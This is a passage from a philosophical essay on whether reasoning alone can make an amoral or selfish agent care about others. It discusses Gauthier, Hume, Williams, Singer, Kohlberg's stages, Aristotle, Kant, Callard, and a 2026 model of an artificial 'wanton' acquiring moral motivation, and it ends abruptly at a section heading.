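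So the selfish Patrick might work through these figures and decide to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier thought of this as more than choosing better means. In a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, Gauthier says a fully rational being can reflect on his standard of deliberation and "change that standard in the light of reflection". Instead of asking whether each action was the best one for him, Patrick would now ask whether it was his part in a fair arrangement.

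### Numbers, crowds and disguises

The calculation treats r as fixed, as though Patrick were joining a population whose habits had already formed. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for someone in that position, surrounded by people who simply follow rules. If two rational people each choose their disposition, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

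The formula shows part of the difficulty, since its second term grows without limit as r approaches zero. The first constrained maximiser in a society of Fooles would find nobody to cooperate with and sometimes lose by trusting someone. Such a society could not reform one person at a time, even if all its members would be better off afterwards.

The formula also assumes that people meet in pairs, so that each can treat cheats differently from honest partners. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of Olympic athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a rival of breaking the agreement, he can't take steroids against that rival and stay clean against everyone else. It is also hard to stop a cheat from using a road or a lighthouse, and the expense of doing so might use up much of the gains from cooperation.

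The ring of Gyges poses more of a problem. People would trust a perfectly disguised cheat as often as they trust a constrained maximiser, and he would get 1 each time instead of u''. Davis imagines a more realistic cheat, a "momentary straightforward maximizer" who behaves like a constrained maximiser all his life and cheats only when cheating can have no later consequences. Davis calculates that, in an equal mixture of the three types, average prison sentences would be about 13.3 years for constrained maximisers, 16 for straightforward ones and 10.7 for momentary ones.

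Gauthier could answer that a man who would cheat on the right occasion already has the disposition to cheat, and that other people might notice it, as they might in the selfish Patrick, who is always working out what he can get away with. It is harder to see what they would notice in a man who has dealt honestly for forty years and may not even know what he would do if he found the ring. Gauthier's argument therefore works better against the Foole, who announces his principles, than against Hume's knave.

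The second step, from having the disposition to acting on it, is also doubtful. Suppose a drug company offers Patrick a large sum to take a pill that will make him terrified of bridges for a week. It might be rational to take the pill, but once he has the money, it would not be rational to walk ten miles to avoid a bridge. Davis reports that Gauthier compares constraint to making threats. It can be advantageous to be the kind of person who carries out threats, even though carrying one out after it has failed only does further damage. But one could equally conclude from that example that a rational man would drop the threat once it had failed.

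This may not matter much for Patrick's conduct. If the disposition has taken hold, he will copy out his records whether or not philosophers call him rational. But getting it to take hold is difficult. A man who has only calculated that he ought to be trustworthy can calculate again when the parcel arrives, and Uzan-Milofsky argues that calculation alone can't make people internalise moral rules. By 1993 Gauthier had given up several main parts of his theory, though he still believed that morality could rest on an agreement among rational people.

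### Trustworthy but indifferent

Suppose the argument succeeds completely. Patrick now keeps his agreements, including the ones he could safely break, and his partners can rely on him. He still doesn't care what happens to them, and he would say he chose to be like this because it benefits him. The cruel Patrick could make the same choice, just as two jailers who enjoy their prisoners' suffering can be scrupulously fair to each other about shifts and pay.

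Pantazatos (2007), in *Motivation, Moral Judgement, and the Justification of Morality*, objects that self-interest leads to moral motivation only by accident. Gauthier made the link less accidental by tying the benefit to a lasting disposition instead of to single actions. But whether the disposition benefits Patrick still depends on how observant his neighbours are and what they can offer him.

The prisoners can offer him nothing. In the formula, if cooperating with someone brings Patrick hardly more than mutual defection would, u'' is hardly greater than u' and the required ratio becomes enormous. If he can take what he wants from people who can't resist, he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because he has nothing to fear from their defection. Uzan-Milofsky notes that Gauthier seems to assume the parties to an agreement need one another about equally. Without that assumption, the theory gives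 the strong no reason to respect infants, severely disabled people or animals, unless someone who can offer the strong something insists on it.

Hume had considered a similar case in the second *Enquiry*, where he imagined rational creatures living among human beings but too weak to resist or to make humans feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply to them. Hume could appeal to humanity because he believed that people have some concern for others. Gauthier wanted an argument that would work even on people with no such concern, so he couldn't assume it.

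One reply is that a disposition Patrick adopts for his own advantage may not stay self-interested. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and often end up wanting it for its own sake, and he thought they could come to love virtue in the same way. Gauthier expected people who benefit from fair cooperation to grow fond of it and of the people they cooperate with. After twenty years of exchanging parcels, the moss-cataloguer might be upset to hear that his rival was ill, out of concern for the rival as well as for the records.

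This seems quite likely to happen to human beings, and reflection would have played a part, since the cataloguer reasoned his way into the arrangement that changed him. But an agent that could keep agreements without forming attachments would not change. The cataloguer's new concern would also go first to his partners, and the persecuted strangers are not among them, since they have never sent him any moss.

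### Hume's correction of sympathy

The Patrick who loves his sister already has some concern for another person, though it is limited. Hume thought such limited concern was normal. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he described how feelings pass from one person to another through sympathy. Someone sees signs of a feeling in another person's face or behaviour and forms an idea of it, which becomes so vivid that he begins to feel it himself. Sympathy is strongest for relatives, friends and people nearby, and faint for distant strangers.

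If people judged character by the strength of these feelings, they would hardly ever agree, and each would change his mind as he moved closer to or further from the person he was judging. Hume argued that people solve this by learning to judge from a general point of view. They leave aside their own interests and their closeness to the person, and consider how his character affects the people who have dealings with him. A man may feel more affection for his own loyal servant than for Marcus Brutus without concluding that the servant is more admirable. Hume compared this to eyesight, where things look smaller from further away and people allow for the distance without thinking.

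From the general point of view, Patrick would judge that prison is as bad for the strangers as it would be for his sister. But Hume admitted that people's feelings don't always change with their judgments, just as a distant house still looks small to someone who knows its real size. Sometimes people correct only what they say. This fits the man who told Virginia that helping would be right but that he didn't care. Hume's account explains how someone with narrow sympathies can come to judge fairly, but more has to happen before he cares.

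### Williams's amoralist

Bernard Williams thought that someone who has sympathy for only a few people might be closer to morality than he seems. Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022) summarises his discussion of a man who rejects morality but still cares about a few people, such as his mother. When she is ill, he looks after her because she needs him. Williams contrasts him with a psychopath, who cares about no one.

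Williams first considers how much such a man would have to give up to be a consistent amoralist. He can't resent or disapprove of the way other people treat him. If the police arrest Patrick, for example, he can dislike it and try to escape, but he can't complain that they have been unfair. He also can't admire himself as especially fine or courageous for having seen through morality. Williams rejects the amoralist's possible claim that everyone would live as he does if they dared, because moral considerations play an important though insecure part in most people's lives.

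The man's concern for his mother matters more, because "she needs help" is already the kind of thought that moves a moral person. He doesn't have to acquire a new sort of motive, since he is capable of acting because someone else is in need. What makes him an amoralist is that he is capricious about whose needs count. To become moral he would have to extend his sympathies to people he has no personal connection with, and also develop some sense of fairness. (Peter Singer describes a similar widening as an expanding circle, and gives reasoning a larger part in it.)

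A man who takes his mother's need as a reason to help her but ignores the same need in everyone else seems inconsistent. Patrick can escape this charge if his reason was always that his sister in particular needs help. Williams did not rely on this inconsistency. He thought such a man needs more imagination and sympathy, and that an argument would not supply them.

Patrick's two old friends were once strangers to him, and he came to care about them by getting to know them, so people outside his circle can come to matter to him. Virginia's detailed descriptions of the prisons might have a little of the same effect. If she can get him to think of one prisoner as a particular man with a bad back and a sister of his own, Patrick may find that he cares what happens to the man. Attending to someone in this way and thinking about what one feels is a kind of reflection, even if nobody has proved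 anything.

The method has weaknesses. Patrick can't get to know ten thousand prisoners, and he may lose interest in the one he has heard about. Love for a few people can also make a man more dangerous to everyone else. He might give the police the names of his sister's neighbours if they offered to leave her alone in return. Pantazatos rejects the extension of sympathy as a justification of morality because it depends on a feeling whose strength is arbitrary. This is a good objection if the aim is to show that Patrick has to help, but it matters less if the question is whether he could come to care, since people's concern for one another often begins by accident.

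But the argument has to start from some concern, and the moss-cataloguer has none. He can understand the sentence "she needs help" and use it to predict what her brother will do. He can even learn to judge from Hume's general point of view by working out what a sympathetic person would approve of, much as a man with no sense of smell could learn from other people which flowers are fragrant. But he would use that point of view only as another way to classify things. Asking him to give strangers the same weight as the people he loves would change nothing, because he loves no one and gives no weight to anyone.

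Perhaps few people are like this, and Virginia's stories might still move a man who seems to care about no one. But Williams would count that as finding something the man is already prepared to care about, not as bringing him to care by reasoning. If the cataloguer has no such concern, the stories will only give him more information about prisons.

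## Stages of moral reasoning: Singer and Kohlberg

Gewirth, Korsgaard and Nagel each asked Patrick to get from his own purposes to everyone's in a single argument. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought people make this move in steps. Someone who relies on one kind of moral reason eventually meets a case it can't settle and has to find a better kind. For example, a boy who thinks an act is wrong if adults punish it has to think again when a teacher punishes the wrong child. On this view, if Patrick kept giving and asking for reasons, he would in time use reasons that gave the prisoners the same weight as himself.

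### Singer's argument from having to justify oneself

*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) begins with early humans, who lived in small groups and, like other social animals, helped their relatives and returned favours. Once they could talk, they could also ask one another for reasons. Suppose a man takes nuts that his neighbours have gathered but lets nobody take his. He can't defend this by saying it benefits him, because his neighbours won't accept that. He could say that the best warriors deserve more nuts. This may be just as self-serving, but it commits him to letting an equally good warrior have as many, and to accepting fewer himself when he can no longer fight.

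From this beginning Singer argues roughly as follows:

1. To defend my conduct to a group, I need a reason that its other members can accept.
2. They won't accept "it benefits me", so I have to judge from a position in which my interests count for no more than theirs just because they are mine.
3. I might propose some other rule, such as a larger share for warriors. If it serves everyone's interests, those interests are what matter. If it is only something I prefer, my preference is one among many.
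4. An ethical decision therefore gives equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects.
5. My group is one among many groups, just as I am one among many people. If "it benefits me" doesn't justify an act, neither does "it benefits us".
6. The interests of strangers therefore count equally too, as do those of animals that can feel pleasure or pain.

To apply the conclusion, Singer suggests imagining that one has to live the lives of everyone affected in turn. He gives the example of choosing between dinner with three friends and a visit to his sick father. He would enjoy the dinner more but would still prefer the series of lives in which he makes the visit, because his father's disappointment would be so much greater than his friends'. Patrick would have to imagine living his own life and then each prisoner's.

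Singer gave up the third step in an afterword to the 2011 edition. A person can be impartial without adding up interests. He may think that nobody should ever push a stranger to his death to save several people, even if he would be one of those saved. Singer had treated convictions like this as preferences to weigh against other preferences. But if they are only preferences, so is the claim that nobody's interests matter more than anyone else's, and Singer has no basis for telling people to satisfy everyone's preferences equally. He came to think the claim about interests must be objectively true, in something like the way mathematical claims are.

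The fifth step has a different weakness, which is that a rule can be acceptable to everyone in a group without being justified to outsiders. The book of Leviticus allowed Israelites to buy slaves from the surrounding nations but forbade them to treat fellow Israelites that way. Every free Israelite could accept the rule, and nobody had to defend it to the Canaanites. Singer recognizes the problem but answers that reasoning tends to go further than the need that started it. Someone who has seen that "because it's me" is a bad reason will notice that "because it's us" is the same kind of reason.

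That depends on why he rejected the earlier reason. If he came to believe that his interests are no more important than his neighbours', it would be arbitrary to stop at the border. But if he gave up saying "it benefits me" only because it didn't persuade his neighbours, he can go on saying "it benefits us" for as long as that persuades them. Singer points out that Jewish, Confucian and Indian teachers independently arrived at versions of the golden rule, which suggests that careful thinkers tend to go further. But these teachers had devoted themselves to asking how everyone should live, which the moss-cataloguer hasn't done. The philosopher Federico Bina also points out that a society's moral progress differs from one person's moral development.

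### Getting on the escalator and getting off

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. Once someone has taken the first step, he can't decide in advance where he will end up. Thomas Hobbes is supposed to have opened Euclid's *Elements* at the 47th theorem and sworn that it was impossible. He then read the proof, and the earlier proofs it relied on, until he had to believe it. People who cut notches in sticks to keep count had no idea that counting would lead to square roots.

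The comparison works well for beliefs. Hobbes came to believe something new about triangles without having to want anything new. In that sense Patrick has already reached the top, since he agrees with Virginia that helping would be right.

It is also unclear why everyone has to start reasoning this way. The reasoning begins when people have to justify themselves, and a hermit doesn't have to, nor does a tyrant whom nobody dares to question or the shepherd with the ring of invisibility. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Singer says this kind of problem troubled him for decades. He had learned from his teacher R. M. Hare that moral words commit anyone who uses them to judging similar cases alike. But a person could stop using moral words and talk about what suited him instead, and Hare's theory didn't explain what would be wrong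 with that.

Someone who starts reasoning about ethics can also stop early. Singer separates what a group can justify from what it is rational for one person to do. He admits that a man could make self-interest his ruling principle and use impartial arguments only to impress other people. This would make him a hypocrite, but not inconsistent. Some criminals reason brilliantly. When Singer was writing, 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and he had no doubt that many of them reasoned at least as well as some of the donors.

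Singer thinks most people will keep following their reasoning for psychological reasons. They dislike noticing that their actions don't fit their beliefs, which the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance. They find it stressful to deceive their friends about what they think, and a life devoted to one's own pleasure tends to become dull. People can also grow attached to something they first used as a means, as when they bought cars for transport and discovered that they liked driving. Similarly, they may start reasoning impartially for the sake of an audience and find that they prefer to act on their conclusions.

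This could happen to the selfish Patrick, who wants a good reputation and so has to defend himself often. It is less likely for the man who told Virginia he didn't care. He has no pretence to keep up, and he has no conflict between principle and conduct unless he already wants to do what he judges right. Festinger observed that even people who feel such a conflict can get rid of it by adopting a convenient belief or losing interest in the subject.

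Singer also offers an evolutionary argument. Natural selection should have eliminated concern for strangers that puts a person at a disadvantage, yet some people give blood to patients they will never meet. He suggests that this concern survives because it comes with the ability to reason, which is too useful to lose. Evolution would have separated the two, he says, if it could easily have done so. But people can follow an argument without acting on it, as Singer's own examples of criminals and non-donors show. Selection could preserve the ability to follow the argument while keeping its influence on behaviour weak, and it would then produce many people like Patrick.

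Singer later came to believe in objective moral truth, but in the afterword he accepts that someone can recognise a reason to give money to Oxfam without being moved to give anything. He wonders whether this makes his victory a Pyrrhic one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes another way to resist Singer. One can accept his principle as an account of what morality requires but deny that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires.

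### Would a superintelligent being be moral?

In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer (2015) applies the same idea to beings, biological or mechanical, that are far more intelligent than humans. If good reasoners are better able to take an impartial ethical view, he writes, there is "some reason to believe" that such beings will do the most good they can, without any special effort on our part. He also argues that, considered impartially, it would not in itself be a catastrophe if some other form of conscious intelligent life replaced humans. He therefore thinks it matters less whether intelligent machines are friendly to humans than whether they favour promoting the well-being of all sentient beings.

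He puts this cautiously, but he still infers what these beings would do from what they would be able to do. Patrick can take an impartial view but goes no further. A superintelligent machine might also lack what starts people reasoning impartially. In his earlier book, Singer expected impartial standards to develop among "rational, social beings", even in a remote galaxy, but a machine more powerful than everyone else combined might not have to justify itself to anyone. The opposing view is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

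### Kohlberg's six stages

Singer cited Kohlberg's research in support of his own account, though he called Kohlberg's theory an interesting speculation, not an established fact. Kohlberg began in the 1950s by reading moral dilemmas to boys in and around Chicago and asking them to explain their answers. In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the money, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

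Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave. He sorted them into six stages:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A possible answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | No, because the police will put him in prison. |
| 2 | Meeting one's own needs and making fair exchanges | Yes, if he wants her back home. She would do it for him. |
| 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of family and friends | Yes. A loving husband wouldn't just watch her die. |
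| 4 | Upholding the law and doing one's duty to society | No. If everyone with a good excuse broke the law, nobody could rely on it. |
| 5 | Protecting basic rights and keeping to rules that people could freely agree on | Yes. Property laws exist for people's benefit, and her right to live comes before his right to a profit. |
| 6 | Following principles that one could accept in anyone's position | Yes, and he should do it for a stranger too. Nobody who might turn out to be the dying woman would let the druggist refuse. |

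People at these stages could easily give the opposite answers. Someone at stage 3 might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because his children would be ashamed of him. Someone at stage 4 might say that he should steal, as long as he pays the druggist back and accepts his sentence, because he promised to look after his wife when he married her. But Kohlberg expected people at the highest stages to agree about most cases, because each would look for a solution that was fair from every position. He called this way of reasoning "moral musical chairs", and it is close to Singer's idea of living everyone's life in turn.

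Each stage deals with something the one before it leaves out. Fear of punishment gives no guidance when nobody is watching. A fair exchange offers nothing to a woman too ill to do anything in return. Being a good husband doesn't settle the matter if the druggist is trying to be a good father. Appealing to the law can settle it, but only by assuming that the law is just, and even a rule most people have agreed to may be unfair to the rest.

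Kohlberg's stages describe how people work out what is right, and a selfish man may do that as well as anyone. He might give a stage 5 answer about Heinz and still charge $2,000 for the drug if he were the one selling it. So we can't place the selfish Patrick at stage 2, or the Patrick who loves his sister at stage 3, just from what they care about.

### What moves a person up a stage

Kohlberg took much of his explanation from the psychologist Jean Piaget. Suppose a girl says that Heinz should steal the drug because people ought to look after themselves. A friend replies that the druggist is looking after himself too. The girl sees that her principle supports both men, and to answer her friend she has to consider the druggist's side as well as Heinz's. Kohlberg called this role-taking. He thought that such disagreements unsettle a person's way of thinking, and that hearing arguments one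 stage above their own helps them rebuild it.

Some experiments support this. In 1966 Elliot Turiel presented arguments to boys aged about twelve and thirteen, either one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above. The boys who heard arguments one stage above changed the most. Moshe Blatt then found that many pupils moved up after a few months of discussing dilemmas in class. Lawrence Walker reported in 1982 that children who heard arguments two stages above their own also improved, but only by one stage. This suggests that they had to work out the next stage for themselves, because if they had just been copying what they heard, some of them should have moved up two.

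All these children were taking part in a discussion and presumably wanted to give good answers. The moss-cataloguer might move up the stages in the same way, and reach a better theory of what Heinz should do, if he found the dilemmas interesting, since an inconsistency can bother a man who doesn't care about the people in the story.

### How good the evidence is

The main test of the sequence is *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), by Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues. They followed 58 boys, who were 10, 13 or 16 at the start, and interviewed them every three or four years for twenty years. Nobody skipped a stage. Participants scored lower than at their previous interview in only about one comparison in twenty, few enough to attribute to measurement error. The study therefore supports the order of the stages well, at least for American men. But most of the men were still at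 stage 4 or below in their thirties, few reached stage 5, and nobody reached stage 6. Kohlberg and his colleagues eventually left stage 6 out of their scoring manual. Higher scores also correlated with more education and a higher IQ, which fits Singer's worry that the scoring might favour people who are good with words.

In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the first four stages almost everywhere, in the expected order. Stage 5 was rare in cities and missing from the traditional villages studied. Snarey thought the scoring system overlooked some serious moral reasoning, especially about communities. Some village leaders in Papua New Guinea, for instance, held the whole community responsible if a man had to steal because nobody would help him. In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries that used a simpler written test, and they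 also found good evidence for the earlier stages.

The evidence is strongest for the stages that matter least to the prisoners. A prison governor at stage 4 may believe that the law requires him to keep them locked up. Equal concern for strangers appears clearly only at stages 5 and 6, which most people never reach. It would be hard to argue from these studies that anyone who keeps thinking will reach them.

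Deliberate practice helps a little. In 1985, André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education programmes. All used Rest's Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate and rank considerations that bear on a dilemma. Programmes based on discussing dilemmas had an average effect of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for ordinary academic courses. Adults gained more than schoolchildren. People can therefore learn to prefer better reasons, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they treat anyone better afterwards.

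### Care, intuition and action

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that his stages measure only one kind of moral thinking. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) she compares two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake treats the Heinz dilemma like a math problem and concludes that a life is worth more than money. Amy worries that if Heinz goes to prison, his wife may fall ill again with nobody to look after her, and she wants him to talk to the druggist and find another way. Jake scores higher by Kohlberg's method. Gilligan heard this ethic of care more often from women, and she argued that Kohlberg, who had built his theory on interviews with boys, had mistaken it for a less advanced form of justice.

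Gilligan's claim about women's scores has not held up well. Walker's 1991 review of 80 studies, with more than 10,000 participants, found almost no difference between the sexes. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies in 2000 and found that women used care reasoning slightly more often than men and justice reasoning slightly less. But Gilligan could still be right that the scoring misses something. Amy notices what will happen to a particular sick woman. Patrick fails to give the prisoners this kind of attention, and he might get Jake's score without it.

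Jonathan Haidt objects that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and find reasons for it afterwards. He and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people said at once that it was wrong. Many mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, they kept to their verdict and said they couldn't explain it. If all moral reasoning worked like this, Kohlberg's stages would only measure how well people defend what they already feel.

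The experiment may show less than that. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people don't believe the brother and sister would come to no harm, which gives them a reason for their judgment. Singer replies with research by Joshua Greene, who asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Most said no. The few who said yes showed more activity in parts of the brain associated with deliberate thought, and Singer takes this as a sign that reasoning can overrule a first reaction. He admits that other researchers have questioned these results. Haidt himself accepts that people change their minds when others argue with them, which Kohlberg's theory relies on.

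Still, these replies don't address a difficulty that Haidt's account raises about Patrick. If most people's concern for others begins in feeling, reasoning may be able to extend and correct that concern but not create it.

Augusto Blasi asked in 1980 whether people who score higher on moral reasoning behave better. About three-quarters of the 75 or so studies he reviewed found some connection with conduct, such as honesty or helping, but it was usually weak. Kohlberg and Daniel Candee replied in 1984 with evidence from a 1964 free-speech sit-in at Berkeley. About one in ten of the students at stage 3 had joined it, compared with nearly three-quarters of those between stages 4 and 5. Kohlberg and Candee argued that people at higher stages are more likely to hold themselves responsible for doing what they judge right.

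This explanation is reasonable, but it adds something to the stages, because a student can think the sit-in is justified and still leave it to other people. Blasi thought a person's idea of himself connects judgment to action. Someone who wants above all to be just will feel he has betrayed himself if he stays at home. Patrick can stay at home without feeling this.

### Stage-six reasons without concern

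People can give reasons from a stage that isn't their own. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students to fill in the Defining Issues Test twice, once as themselves and once as a political radical would. Conservative students scored considerably higher when they answered as radicals, so they evidently understood the higher-stage considerations but didn't normally choose them. Kohlberg's interviews are harder to fake because people have to produce the arguments themselves, but a language model or a clever person who had read enough moral philosophy could fake them.

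Patrick might do this sincerely. If asked about Heinz, he could imagine being the wife, the druggist and Heinz in turn, and work out which rule he would accept in every position. His answer would deserve the top score. But he would learn from role-taking only what other people want and how things look to them. Confidence tricksters and torturers need to know that too, and the cruel Patrick might be better at role-taking than Virginia.

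The stages still matter. A man who cares about a few people and reasons at stage 3 may neglect strangers because he has never seen why they should count, and a better argument might change that. The selfish man may get into the habit of fairness by having to argue for it. But both men have some motive that the argument can engage, whether love, a wish to think well of themselves or a dislike of being caught out. The cataloguer has no such motive, so he can learn every stage as he learned the mosses, without becoming any more moral.

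Kohlberg partly recognised the problem. He thought that a person at stage 6 could still ask "Why be moral?", and he speculated about a seventh stage in which the person would find an answer. He did not claim to have measured this stage. It would begin in despair at how small and brief a human life is, and end when the person came to see himself as part of a larger whole. Kohlberg described this as closer to religious experience than to another argument about justice. The moss-cataloguer isn't in despair, and he has no particular reason to ask why he should be moral.

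## Coming to care by endorsing or practising new values

An amoral agent who cares about cataloguing moss but not about people can still learn every stage of moral reasoning, because reasoning about people doesn't require caring about them. To become good in the fullest sense, he would need a final aim he doesn't have. People do acquire new final aims, as when a man who found babies dull becomes a devoted uncle. It is harder to explain how anyone could do this deliberately and for a reason.

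Suppose the cataloguer asks Virginia why he should try to care about strangers. She might appeal to something he already wants, such as company on his field trips, but that gives him a reason to care only while he gets the company. If she says that strangers matter, she gives him a reason he could appreciate only after he had changed. Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018) reproduces part of an interview in which Callard raises the same puzzle about music. Why should someone who doesn't see the value of classical music take a class in appreciating it? The natural answer is that the music is valuable, but that person can't see this yet.

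### Aristotle on habit

Aristotle thought that people could do good acts before they did them for the right reason. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, as they learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it. He argues that someone can do a just act without already being just, much as a pupil can spell a word correctly when a teacher prompts him. To act as a just person does, he must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

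A boy may first share his food because his father insists. If he keeps sharing, and his father praises him and his friends are pleased, he may come to enjoy it and feel ashamed when he is greedy. Aristotle thought that enjoying good actions was a sign that someone had acquired the virtue. The boy can learn why sharing is good later, when he already likes doing it. Aristotle also thought that arguments had little effect on people without this training, and he compared the listener's soul to soil that a farmer has to prepare before sowing.

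Patrick is an adult, so nobody can make him share his food. The selfish Patrick might still start sending money to the prisoners' families to please Virginia's influential friends, and come to like doing it. But repetition alone is not enough, since many people pay taxes for decades without coming to enjoy it. If Patrick sends the money by standing order, he may never even think about the families.

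Habits can also make people worse. Aristotle observed that people become bad builders by building badly. Similarly, a jailer who beats prisoners may come to enjoy it. Aristotle also thought it could become too late to change. An unjust man could once have avoided becoming unjust, but he can't stop being unjust just by wishing to, any more than he can call back a stone he has thrown.

### Kant's change of heart

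Kant thought even a wicked person could always become good. *The Change of Heart, Moral Character and Moral Reform* (Damstra, 2023) explains how this is supposed to work. According to Kant, each person has a fundamental maxim, a rule about whether duty or self-love comes first. A good person follows self-love only when it doesn't conflict with duty, while a bad person treats self-love as a good enough reason to act even when it does. Kant allows nothing in between, because duty has no exceptions, and someone who deliberately makes one has the bad maxim at that time. He also held that everyone starts with the bad maxim.

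To become good, a person therefore needs a revolution in his way of thinking, in which he puts duty first. After that comes what Kant calls "incessant labouring and becoming". As Damstra interprets Kant, the revolution includes a commitment that the person makes at a particular time, like a solemn vow. Kant thought it was futile to fight one's vices separately, because that leaves their common root in place. The person also has to stop making excuses for what he has done. By examining himself he can find out that he has acted badly, but when he has acted well, he can never be sure that he did so from duty alone.

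Kant says that if you often help people, "your beneficence will produce love of man in you". He also says people should seek out the poor, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. So if Patrick decided to put duty first, Virginia could suggest that he start by visiting a prisoner.

This is a plausible account of how a man could come to care after making the decision, but Kant doesn't explain why he would make it. The man's old maxim puts self-love first, so it can't be his basis for adopting the new one, and Damstra says that in this sense the choice must be groundless. Kant admitted that the change "surpasses every concept of ours", but he thought it must be possible because we have a duty to become good, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

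Kant also placed the choice of a fundamental maxim outside space and time. Gordon Michalson objected that a person's earlier efforts could not then affect his present character. Damstra replies that a choice made outside time is compatible with gradual improvement, and that a person's efforts in ordinary life can give him a stable character. Even if this reply works, we still don't know what thoughts could lead Patrick to choose differently.

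Kant thought a person with no receptiveness to the moral law would be "morally dead", and that no human being is like this, so he doesn't start with someone like the moss-cataloguer. If he was right, Patrick feels some pull towards helping but gives it too little weight. Otherwise, some people have nothing from which to begin the change.

### Callard's aspiration

In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard tries to fill the gap by arguing that a person can see enough of a value to want to see it better. A student in a music class may suspect that her friends hear something in a symphony that she misses. She knows that her reasons for taking the class are not quite the right ones, since she can't yet give a music lover's reason. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through the slow movement. If the class goes well, she will need the chocolate less as she begins to enjoy the music.

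Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class a proleptic reason. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that such reasons are provisional because they rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect grasp" of something good. Callard sees the student's decision as one part of a much longer transformation, so the student can be unsure what she is looking for and correct herself as she goes.

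Callard describes the aspirant as trying to see the world as someone who already has the value sees it. This approach would suit the Patrick who wishes he were different, especially if he admires Virginia. He could write to a prisoner, show her the reply and ask what she notices. At first he might see only complaints about the food. She might point out that the man asks about everyone else's health and never mentions his own. If Patrick later winces at his first letter, he has begun to see what was wrong with it.

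It is less clear whether Patrick's reason for writing was internal, meaning based on motives he already had. *Proleptic Reasons*, a chapter by Callard, argues that it was not, because learning to value something new can't just be a way to satisfy one's old values. A follower of Williams could reply that Patrick already wanted to become more like Virginia, which was motive enough. But both sides agree that he had something to start from.

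That starting point may be very weak. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, objects that Callard's aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. If so, it is hard to see what would keep them going. The Patrick who told Virginia that helping would be right already has some intellectual respect for morality, but it hasn't led him to write any letters.

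The moss-cataloguer doesn't feel that he is missing anything, but he might infer that he is from how much other people fuss about one another. He might then become curious, as a man with no ear for music might wonder why people go to concerts. Curiosity could lead him to visit the prison and study the people there. He might become fond of one of them, or he might write a good paper on prisoners without coming to care about any of them.

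### How a wanton might become moral

In 2026, Michele Campolo, an independent AI researcher, proposed a way for general reasoning to produce the missing motive. He begins with a wanton, Frankfurt's term for an agent that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. He mainly has artificial agents in mind but thinks something similar happens to some people, especially moral philosophers.

Campolo treats each influence on the wanton, such as an instinct, a habit or an emotion, as a force. Each force has a vector, a list of numbers showing how strongly it pushes towards each available action. The wanton adds the vectors and takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces is the wanton's sense of what is worth doing, which reasoning can change.

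Suppose a hungry wanton has a loaf of bread and meets a stranger who has no food. It can keep the loaf, share it, or wait:

| Force | Keep | Share | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Habit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The wanton keeps the loaf. But suppose it thinks more about how hungry the stranger must be, and its scores for what seems worth doing change from (0, 4, 1) to (0, 6, 1). The totals are now (6, 7, 4), so it shares the loaf.

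Hunger made the difference in the first case. Without it, the totals would have been (1, 5, 3) and the wanton would have shared, while removing either of the other forces would not have changed what it did. In the second case, the wanton would still have shared without either hunger or habit, but it would have kept the loaf without the extra thinking. Campolo would say that general reasoning was the main thing moving it.

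It is still a wanton, because it has no preference about which force should win. Campolo thinks it would acquire one roughly as follows:

1. It learns to reason because reasoning helps with many tasks, and eventually it can reason about abstract subjects, including its own reasoning.
2. It notices that different forces determine its actions, and that it would sometimes act differently if it reasoned differently.
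3. It asks whether it could be wrong about what is worth doing, and whether acting on its conclusions is itself worth doing.
4. It concludes that reducing suffering and promoting well-being are among the things most worth doing.
5. It compares following reliable reasoning with letting hunger and habit interfere. Interference seems much like bad reasoning, so it prefers to follow reliable reasoning.

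At the last step it has a second-order volition and is no longer a wanton. Campolo describes another way of getting there, in which the agent may think that if some things are good or bad in themselves, it had better act accordingly, and that if nothing is, its choice doesn't matter. He expects the agent to form the preference by applying ways of thinking that it learned while solving other problems. Unlike Gewirth, he doesn't say that an agent who rejected this reasoning would contradict itself.

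### The step Campolo assumes

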